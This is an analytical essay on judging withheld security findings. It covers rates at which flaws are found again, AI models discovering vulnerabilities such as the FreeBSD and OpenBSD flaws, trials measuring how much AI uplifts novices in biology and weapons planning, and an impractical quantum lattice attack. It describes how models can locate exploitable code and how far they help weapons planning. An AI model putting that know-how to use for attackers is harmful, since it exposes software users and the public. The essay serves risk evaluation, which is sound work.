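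Schrottenloher's paper had no effect on Google's proof, which the company had already patched after Trail of Bits' forgery. The patched proof still showed that Google held its circuit, even though a working equivalent was now on a public code server.

Two months is only the shortest time anyone has disclosed. Schrottenloher published his result because he wanted it to be fully reproducible. An intelligence agency that did the same work in three weeks, or had done it in 2024, would have said nothing. However, Google had already published most of what was needed, so a finding without that published groundwork might well take longer to rediscover.

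### What an announcement gives away

Gidney now thinks that proving the circuits existed was the wrong strategy, for three reasons that apply to other withheld findings too.

Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks that announcing "we have a solution but won't share it" could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper led directly to a public competition to design better point-addition circuits, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026). By September it had produced a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. That circuit uses fewer qubits and almost 40% fewer gates than Google's smaller circuit, though the two projects count some resources differently.

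Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced person can find a flaw after only a hint that some library contains one. Google gave more than a hint by publishing the number of qubits and gates that a successful design would need.

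Finally, an announcement identifies someone who can be forced to talk. Cryptographers call beating a secret out of its owner "rubber-hose cryptanalysis". Gidney writes that if powerful quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to publish a proof that you alone knew how to drastically reduce the resources an attack needs. Coercion would also give the finding directly to someone willing to misuse it, and the public might never find out.

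All three problems would arise if a trusted laboratory simply said it had the result. A proof makes them somewhat worse by removing doubt, since people are reluctant to spend two months chasing a result that might be a mistake.

Gidney concludes that researchers "should just publish openly". How convincing this is depends on how much harm two months of secrecy would have prevented. In the earlier mail-server example, an attack added $30 million a year in expected harm. Keeping the attack secret for two months would prevent $5 million of that harm, or nearly all of it if the vendor got a fix to users in that time.

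Google's circuits were different. Two months of secrecy prevented no thefts, because no machine could run them. Gidney puts the chance that such a machine could exist within years at more than 10% but less than 50%, and replacing vulnerable cryptography also takes years. To do much good, the secret would have had to last about as long as the replacement. Meanwhile defenders had to plan around figures they could not fully examine. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that they gained more from Schrottenloher's open design, which let them check the numbers for themselves. (Ivezic runs a consultancy that advises on exactly this sort of planning.)

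Google could reply that defenders got the estimates in March and that trying to keep the circuits secret had little downside. That's a fair defence of the experiment, but not much reason to repeat it. Gidney's case for open publication seems right for attacks that nobody can yet carry out and that will take years to fix. It is much weaker for a flaw that a vendor can repair in three weeks, because even a secret that leaks after two months has lasted long enough for the vendor to repair the flaw.

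### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Whether a finding stays secret until the problem is fixed depends on how quickly other people discover it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this for software flaws.

Ablon and Bogart measured the share of BUSBY's stock of exploits that outsiders found and disclosed each year. They removed those already public, then counted how many more became public over the following year. The median was 5.76% for one year and 0.87% for 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%.

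In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported. Their first version, in July, put the rate of these duplicates at 15% to 20% a year. They then realised that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automated testing. The corrected version, in October, puts the rate at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

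If the chance of someone else finding a flaw is *r* each year and stays the same, the chance that it happens within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

| Yearly rate | Basis | Found again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 16% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 33% |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, top of their first range | 49% |

The 16% figure is probably too low for a new finding. Ablon and Bogart followed the 127 exploits from the day BUSBY discovered each flaw and estimated that outsiders found 21% within one year and 37% within three. The yearly median is lower partly because a median ignores how high the rate was in the worst years. The yearly stock also seems to include exploits whose status nobody could determine.

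The other two results are shaky for a different reason. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the public fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that the vendor has already repaired. More than 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android came within the first month. With duplicates concentrated so early, the yearly rate isn't steady, and compounding it could overstate the risk if people find the easy flaws quickly and the rest are much harder to find. It could also understate the risk, since the counting stops when the fix appears. For 2017, around a third within three years seems a reasonable guess.

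The studies also looked at different flaws and different finders. BUSBY chose flaws that worked well in real attacks, and its developers may have found them by slow manual analysis. Many public researchers use fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of junk input until it crashes, which tend to find different flaws. Herr and colleagues counted a match whenever two parties reported the same flaw to its vendor, so two people running similar fuzzers could easily produce one. Herr and colleagues also point out that RAND's dataset is small and private, which makes it hard to check.

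Neither study measured what attackers hold in secret, because both counted only people who reported flaws, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. Ablon and Bogart think that two secret stocks might overlap more than their figures suggest, since the groups that hold them look for similar flaws with similar methods. The stocks might also overlap less, since each group needs only a few flaws per target and stops looking once it has them. Herr and colleagues had applied their rates to the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) stock of flaws, but they removed that section from the corrected version because too little is publicly known about what the agency holds.

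A leak of NSA hacking tools provides one small piece of direct evidence. Someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That is 20%, but with a sample of five, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

### When everyone searches with the same models

By 2026 many people were using AI to look for flaws, often with the same few models. Willy Tarreau, a software maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), reported that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most were correct. The list was also getting duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before".

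Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, saw independent groups using language models report the same flaw while its details were still confidential. Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg, 2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, replied that duplicates were reaching the kernel team within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" and warned that if you found a bug with AI, somebody else probably did too.

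AI companies' findings also overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found the same kind of cryptographic weakness before their December 2026 warning. In an April 2026 release of OpenSSL, the project credited Anthropic with finding one flaw. Fort, a researcher at the security company AISLE, writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE had reported the flaw 63 days earlier. AISLE competes with Anthropic in this area, so Fort had a reason to publicise the overlap.

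These accounts can't be used to calculate what share of all flaws had a second finder, and maintainers remember the duplicates that annoy them. One dissenter, the AI security vendor ROI AI, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that it had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project and none had yet been called a duplicate. That is a small sample, though. If the true duplicate rate were 12.7%, twelve reports would include no duplicates about one time in five.

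Even so, there is good reason to expect more overlap than in 2017, because two people who ask the same model similar questions about the same code will often get similar answers. It is sensible to treat a flaw as already public if a public model finds it with a simple request, since a criminal can make the same request. Jacob Bachmeyer, in the discussion that Lang joined, concluded that everyone should treat flaws found by language models as already public. That goes too far as a general rule, because someone still has to point a model at the right program and recognise a real flaw among the false alarms.

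The assumption is harder to defend when the finder used a model that nobody else has.

### Could other models have found Anthropic's flaws?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model available only to selected organisations. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and it described a few in detail. One was a 17-year-old flaw that gives an attacker full control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system with the NFS file-sharing service. Another was a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, a related system.

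AISLE then tested whether smaller models could recognise the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, and telling them that it handles incoming network data and that the sender controls a particular length. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model reconstructed the whole problem, a second came close, and another labelled the code secure.

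This is weaker evidence than it sounds that attackers already knew about the FreeBSD flaw, because the models had a great deal of help. AISLE gave them the right function from FreeBSD's enormous codebase and described the risky input. Fort acknowledges that the test did not show that these models could find the flaw on their own.

A follow-up test weakened the result further. AISLE gave six of the models the function containing the flaw Anthropic had showcased, and the same function after repair, running each version three times per model. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, so they were only one and a half times as likely to answer "vulnerable" when the flaw was there as when it wasn't. Three of the models gave that answer every time, so their success on the original test was no evidence that they could recognise the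 flaw.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to what an attacker would face. For each flaw, it gave five models the entire file containing it and eight attempts each. In 80 attempts, the models named the right function as their main finding only three times, and none of those answers was complete. When Semgrep gave the models only the relevant function, the three leading commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right function.

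In response, AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look, and reports that it repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using small models. This is better evidence than the original test. But AISLE built the scanner after the flaw had become public, so it already knew which flaw the scanner should find. An attacker would also have to sort the real flaw from the false alarms. If a scanner checked 100,000 functions and wrongly flagged 5% of them, the attacker would have 5,000 false alarms to investigate.

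AISLE runs its own system for finding flaws, built on widely available models, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's restricted model. Semgrep also benefits from its own result, which favoured combining AI with the kind of conventional filtering it sells. These interests don't make either company's numbers wrong, and both published enough detail for others to check them.

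Together the tests suggest that in April 2026 an attacker who asked a model to look through a file would probably have missed these flaws, but one who knew which function to examine would probably have found the one in FreeBSD. The tests can't show whether anyone had found either flaw by other means during the 17 or 27 years it was in public code. They do suggest that a company could have spared an attacker most of the search by naming the affected function, even if it withheld all other technical details.

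### Why a known flaw needs a faster repair

If attackers already have a finding, publishing the details would add little danger, but people may be using the attack now.

In the mail-server example, if no attacker knows the attack, publishing it would add $30 million a year in expected harm until users install a fix. If every attacker knows it, publishing adds no harm, but the flaw is already causing $30 million a year in expected harm, so each month of delay in fixing it costs $2.5 million. If attackers who know it make half the attempts, publishing would add $15 million a year, and each month of delay already costs $1.25 million.

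A second report of the same flaw is therefore useful even when both finders are honest, because it shows that the flaw is easier to find than the vendor might have hoped and that attackers are more likely to have it too. ROI AI doubts that duplicates are common but agrees that they should raise a flaw's priority. Herr and colleagues similarly advised in 2017 that, if two flaws are equally severe, the vendor should first fix the one in the software where people more often find the same flaws.

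Attackers differ in what they know. An intelligence agency might have used a flaw for years while ordinary criminals knew nothing about it. The agency's targets would need a repair immediately, but publishing the details before the repair was ready could do a lot of harm, because it would give the attack to thousands of criminals.

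## How much the finding adds to what attackers can already do

Counterfactual uplift is the gap between an attacker's chances of success with the finding (p1) and without it (p0). It depends on who the attacker is, what they are trying to do and what tools they already have. An inexperienced teenager may be unable to use a new attack on a mail server, and an intelligence agency with four other ways in may hardly need it.

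### One finding, three attackers

Suppose Priya's attack leaks before the vendor has a fix, and every attacker wants to copy one company's email within a month. The finding matters only where the attacker would otherwise have failed. If *q* is the chance that it turns such a failure into a success, then

uplift = p1 − p0 = (1 − p0) × *q*

The formula assumes that the finding never spoils an attempt that would have worked. This is not quite true, because a gang could waste a whole month on Tom's mistaken attack. The numbers in the table are invented.

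| Attacker | Attempts per year | p0 | *q* | p1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 89 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Skilled criminal group | 10 | 10% | 33% | 40% | 30 points |
| State agency | 1 | 95% | 90% | 99.5% | 4.5 points |

The novices cannot turn forty pages of description into a working program. The state agency can, but it would have failed only 5% of the time without the description. The criminal groups gain the most, because they have the skill to use the attack and mostly lack another way in.

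Averaged over all 100 attempts, p0 is about 2% and p1 is about 5%, the same figures used earlier for this attack. At $10 million per success, the finding adds about $31 million a year, 96% of it from the criminal groups. The average uplift of three points is therefore not accurate for any of these attackers.

The novices' chance of success doubles, but only from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Studies of uplift often report ratios, but the added expected harm depends on the absolute increase, which here is one in a thousand.

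A small uplift for novices may not stay small. If one of the criminal groups turned Priya's document into a program with a start button and sold it, *q* for novices might rise from 0.1% to 20%. Their 89 attempts would then produce about 18 extra successes a year, causing $178 million in harm. An AI model that could write the program from the description would have the same effect.

The uplift also depends on the target. Against a well-defended foreign ministry, the state agency might have a p0 of 5% and a *q* of 60%, for an uplift of 57 points. Someone who says that a finding "would only help amateurs" or "would only help states" is making a claim about particular targets, even if they don't name them.

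### Marginal risk

People who argue about publishing AI models have had to work through the same comparison. An open model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging such models by their marginal risk. This is the amount by which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. Their framework has six steps:

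1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the risk given those defences.
5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

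The list applies equally well to a withheld result if "this finding" replaces "open models". The existing risk and defences determine p0, and the evidence of marginal risk is the evidence that p1 is higher than p0.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. For instance, a model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens that anyone could find online. Lena's textbook page has the same problem.

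They then applied the framework to two threats. They judged the marginal risk considerable for altered sexual images of real people, because open models let people with no skill at photo editing make images of a chosen person. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws. That second judgement was reasonable in February 2024, but by 2026 the Linux kernel's security list was receiving AI-found flaws every day, so an estimate of marginal risk should include its date.

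The idea has been easier to endorse than to apply. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found only one of seven large AI developers, Anthropic, that had reported a trial with human participants.

### Measuring uplift with a trial

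The most direct way to estimate p1 and p0 is to have some people attempt a task with the aid and others without it. If participants choose their own group, the keenest may all choose the aid, and the effect of their enthusiasm will be mistaken for uplift, so researchers assign people at random. They give everyone the same task and don't tell the scorers which group each result came from. They report a confidence interval, a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well.

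*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology, which followed this design. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone scored them.

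The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a measured uplift of −1.4 points. Because so few people succeeded, a rough 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their pooled results from all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the data are consistent with either.

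People who predicted the result did badly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of participants to finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. That uplift of 15 percentage points is well outside the interval. This error matters for withheld findings because, without a trial, estimates of uplift usually come from experts who read the document and imagine what someone else could do with it.

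### Trials on paper

Most trials ask for a written plan instead of laboratory work. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model by giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points.

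Dividing one average by the other gives the reported uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below both, but the company thought it was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That was sensible, because the measurement was very imprecise. If each average could be off by 13 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3.

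The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 1.53 times under the same grading rules, so Opus 4 was only about 1.65 times as helpful as a model that already existed. Someone deciding whether to release one more model needs the recent baseline. The 2023 baseline is also useful because, if each new model is compared only with the last one, many small increases can add up to a large uplift that no single test reveals.

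Computer-based tests have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose 12 percentage points, from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

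AI gave participants an advantage on every set of problems but one. For that set, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and the group without AI scored 58% against 53% for the group with it. Zhang and colleagues think the paper already provided most of what AI could have contributed. This result is less reliable than the others because some participants were missing part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it suggests that one document can help about as much as access to a powerful model, which is a reason to take some withheld findings seriously.

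*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran with researchers from the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The team set the criteria in advance, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some plans written with the model's help had instructions as good as an expert's, but the team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Even excellent instructions add little if people can do nearly as well with a search engine.

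Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. To measure the second kind, they had one group write plans without the model and revise them with it on another day. Nobody revised a plan for a second day without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. The distinction is still useful for judging a withheld finding, because a criminal group that is stuck on one step of an attack may gain far more from the missing piece than a group that has not started.

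### Why a better plan may not mean a successful attack

A grader can give partial credit for a flawed plan, but one fatal mistake makes an attack fail. In the Opus 4 trial, every participant made at least one critical error, including those with access to the model. If only plans that would work as written had counted as successes, both groups would have scored zero and the measured uplift would have been zero.

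A later trial shows how much the two measures can differ. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task and checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would ruin the procedure. Those using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, while those using the older Opus 4.6 made 6.6. If the errors were equally likely and independent, about 0.7% of protocols written with Mythos Preview and 0.03% of those written with Opus 4.6 would contain none. The chance of a flawless protocol would be 27 times higher with Mythos Preview, but the increase would be less than one percentage point.

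The calculation is crude, because errors tend to cluster and a determined team would find and fix some of them. The groups were also small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6. In an earlier trial, the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than Opus 4.6. Its users had four days instead of three, which could explain the difference, but so could chance.

Laboratory work involves difficulties that a written test leaves out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write those questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single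 AI model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching.

A reanalysis in November 2026 weakened the conclusion, which some people had drawn from the trial, that the need for practical skill would keep novices from misusing biology whatever advice they got. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the notebooks and AI conversations for one of the tasks. The original data had suggested that 56 participants with AI reached the hands-on stage with the right materials and that only 12 of them succeeded. The reanalysis found that only 29 had both chosen the right materials and used a suitable method. Many of the others, often after bad advice from a model, had made mistakes at the planning stage, which they could have done entirely on a computer.

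Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count. That may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who got the planning right were probably more capable. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but offers little reassurance about current ones. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard.

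### Running the same trial on a secret

A trial of Priya's attack would be simpler than a trial in biology. An independent team could install the mail server on clean machines, recruit security testers and give a random half of them her document. Both groups would have two weeks, the usual tools and the best public AI models. The share of each group that broke in would give p1 and p0 for people at that skill level.

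Her team could improve on the AI trials by giving the control group a placebo. Zhang and colleagues could not hide from participants whether they had AI, because no placebo for it exists. For a document, the placebo could be forty plausible pages about an attack that every tester already knows, such as an expanded version of Lena's textbook page. Reading it might waste the control group's time and make p0 too low, so a careful trial would include a further group with no document.

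The need for secrecy makes the experiment harder to run. The people who receive the document learn the secret and cannot unlearn it. If 32 people see it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 28%. Telling the control group which part of the server to attack would also give away much of the finding and raise p0, the group's success rate, but without that hint they might go after a different flaw.

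In the invented example, a study would need about 32 people in each group to detect the criminal groups' uplift, from 10% to 40%, four times out of five. With five people in each group, a standard test would detect it only about 5% of the time. Detecting the smaller uplifts would take far larger samples, about 200 agencies per group for the state agency, which is more than exist, and about 23,500 people per group for the novices.

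Participants who already know the secret or work for its holder need no new clearance, but their expectations could bias the result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tested whether AI agents help researchers reproduce published results, shows this problem in a harmless setting. All five participants were also co-authors, and they acknowledge that their expectations could have influenced how they worked. A company that has just announced a dangerous finding has an even stronger reason to hope for a particular answer.

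Cleared volunteers also differ from real criminals and spies. They have less time and less to gain, they may be more skilled than most criminals, and they cannot buy stolen passwords. Governments will not make their weapons programmes available for trials, so judgements about the most capable attackers rest largely on expert opinion. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but remained below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of the next version, found that most of it depended on people probing the model and judging its advice.

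AI agents could solve some of these problems when the whole task takes place on a computer. A laboratory could give Priya's document to 500 copies of an agent on machines with no internet connection, give the decoy to 500 others, and delete every copy afterwards, so none of them could sell the secret. In the virology trial, Anthropic also had agents write protocols without human help, and these protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by people using the same model. But because the runs would all use one model, they would give a precise estimate for an attacker who hands the job to that model and a much rougher one for a gang with ten years of experience.

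### What cryptography can add to a trial

Neither a commitment nor a zero-knowledge proof can replace the trial, because someone still has to watch people attempt the task without the finding. But both can make it harder to cheat.

Before the trial starts, the organisers can commit to the task, the definition of success, the number of participants and the method of analysis. This stops them from quietly choosing whichever definition gives the answer they want. Hong and colleagues did much the same by registering their plan with a public service. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for one task. They disclosed the change and gave a practical reason. A commitment would let others detect an undisclosed change, but someone would still have to judge whether the reason for a disclosed one was good.

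Random assignment can be checked too. The US standards agency NIST runs a beacon that publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The Active Site team announced which of the beacon's future numbers it would use, and a statistician fed them into a program that assigned people to groups. Because the numbers were unpredictable, nobody could steer the best participants towards one group.

The organisers can commit to the scores before learning who had the document. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the committed scores, analysed by the committed method, give an uplift of 30 points, without revealing the scores or the finding. The proof would be just as valid if the control group had not worked on the task during the two weeks, but the uplift would then not measure how much the finding helped.

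## How severe the harm would be

The mail-server calculations so far have used $10 million as the harm from each successful attack. A trial with security testers would not check that figure, because the harm depends on who uses the server, how they protect it and how quickly they can recover. An evaluator can make a more realistic estimate by splitting severity into parts. The answers in the table's last column are invented.

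| Part | Question | Priya's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | How much money, time or computing does an attempt take? | An afternoon and a rented computer |
| Conditions | What has to be true of the target? | An optional calendar feature must be on |
| Exposure | How many people or systems meet those conditions? | A tenth of the servers in use |
| Defences and remedies | What would stop the attack or limit the damage? | Common alarm systems halve the loss |
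| Speed of repair | How long until most of those exposed are safe? | One month |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the harm? | Owners can rebuild a server, but thieves keep the email |

Cost and conditions affect how often attackers succeed, so strictly they belong in p1 and the number of attempts. Evaluators usually consider them alongside the other factors, because an attack nobody can afford does no harm, however many people are exposed.

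Priya's attack was supposed to add $30 million a year in expected harm. If it works on only a tenth of servers and attackers choose their targets blindly, that falls to $3 million. Alarm systems halve it to $1.5 million a year, and a repair after one month limits the total to $125,000. If attackers can scan the internet for servers with the calendar feature on, the total rises to $1.25 million. Her forty pages, their hash and any proof about them are the same in every case.

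### A correct attack that nobody could run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new way for a future quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model discovered the attack, and that AI models also wrote proofs that software can check. Anthropic released the proofs with the papers. This revealed more than a zero-knowledge proof would, because anyone could read the whole method as well as confirm that it was correct.

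The attack concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so NIST based two of its main post-quantum standards on them. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the cryptography more efficient. Anthropic's algorithm exploits that pattern.

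Its advantage is asymptotic, meaning that it appears as the problem grows very large. A delivery company that charges $10,000 to open an account and 1 cent a parcel is asymptotically much cheaper than one that charges $5 a parcel with no account fee. But a customer sending fewer than about 2,000 parcels would pay less with the second company.

The same thing can happen with attacks, on a far larger scale. Suppose the best old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/2) operations and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). These formulas are invented, but the second grows at what cryptographers call a quasi-polynomial rate, as Anthropic's algorithm does when the number of structured pieces stays fixed.

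| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^3380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^5120 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one at a size of about 6,400, where each takes around 2^3200 operations, too many for anyone to run. At size 256 the new attack is far slower than the old one, although a mathematician would be right to call it a major advance.

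CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found the same pattern in the real attack. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of outside cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks before publication. It judged that breaking NIST's current standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. It called the scale "galactic". In Ilanko's *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity* (2026), the mathematician Steven Galbraith explains the term by analogy with a recipe that needs more eggs than all the world's chickens can produce.

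Using assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If a billion quantum computers had each performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total number of operations would have 36 digits.

The standards also grow in an awkward direction for the attack. The speed-up comes from increasing *n*, the size of each structured piece, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by using more pieces. If *k* is the number of pieces, called the rank, CIRG gives the running time as roughly

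*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. If that polynomial were *k*², doubling the number of pieces would quadruple the exponent.

Some people had to judge the attack before they could see any of this. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew of the result early, posted a hash of the paper's title to show that he knew it. Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, concluded from the title that these structured lattice problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but he also warned that the attack was impractical and no imminent danger. After the paper came out, he wrote in an update that the most important new information was the attack's heavy dependence on rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum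 Algorithms*).

Other bodies reached the same practical conclusion as CIRG. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the attack needed resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

For now, the added harm is zero, because reading the main paper's 283 pages brings an attacker no closer to reading anyone's messages. Few findings could be more severe if severity depended only on how widely ML-KEM is used. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it to protect messages.

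Four months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed almost the opposite case, an attack that took little computing but affected no deployed system. Its Claude Mythos Preview model attacked HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in a few hours on one server, the model recovered keys that would let someone forge signatures for two public test challenges.

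### Why the reviewers expected a better attack

CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect that someone will improve the lattice attack soon. The first version of an algorithm is rarely the best, and Aaronson points out that large constants "can be and very often are improved".

How much an improvement helps an attacker depends on its kind, and one good idea might achieve what decades of ordinary tuning could not. In the invented example, making the new attack a trillion times faster would reduce the operations it needs at size 256 from 2^1280 to about 2^1240, which is still far too many to carry out. But the 20 in its formula is in the exponent. Reducing it to 2 would bring the total down to 2^128, the same as the old attack. Reducing it to 1 would give 2^64, which a thousand quantum computers, each performing a billion operations a second, could finish in about seven months.

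Nobody knows whether the real algorithm can be improved that much. Aaronson writes in his update that the effect on actual encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the dependence on rank. CIRG similarly asks whether improvements will make the standards people use easier to break, since a better result for enormous values of *n* might not help when *n* is 256.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, describes a separate attack on structured lattices that needs no quantum computer. The attack's constants are so large that the document gives no concrete size at which it would beat known methods. Although neither attack is practical, finding two in a month suggests that researchers have more to find. Anthropic said its own result had lowered its long-term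 confidence in structured lattices.

CIRG still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. An organisation that stopped because of the new attack would stay on older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. Google's smaller circuit could break Bitcoin's elliptic curve with about 90 million of its most resource-intensive gates, or roughly 2^26. The counts measure slightly different things, but that can't account for the gap between 2^26 and more than 2^1000.

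Ryan advises organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to replace keys could introduce a mistake that exposes data today. CIRG suggests choosing the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another. Both recommendations make sense for an attack that is harmless now but might become harmful later.

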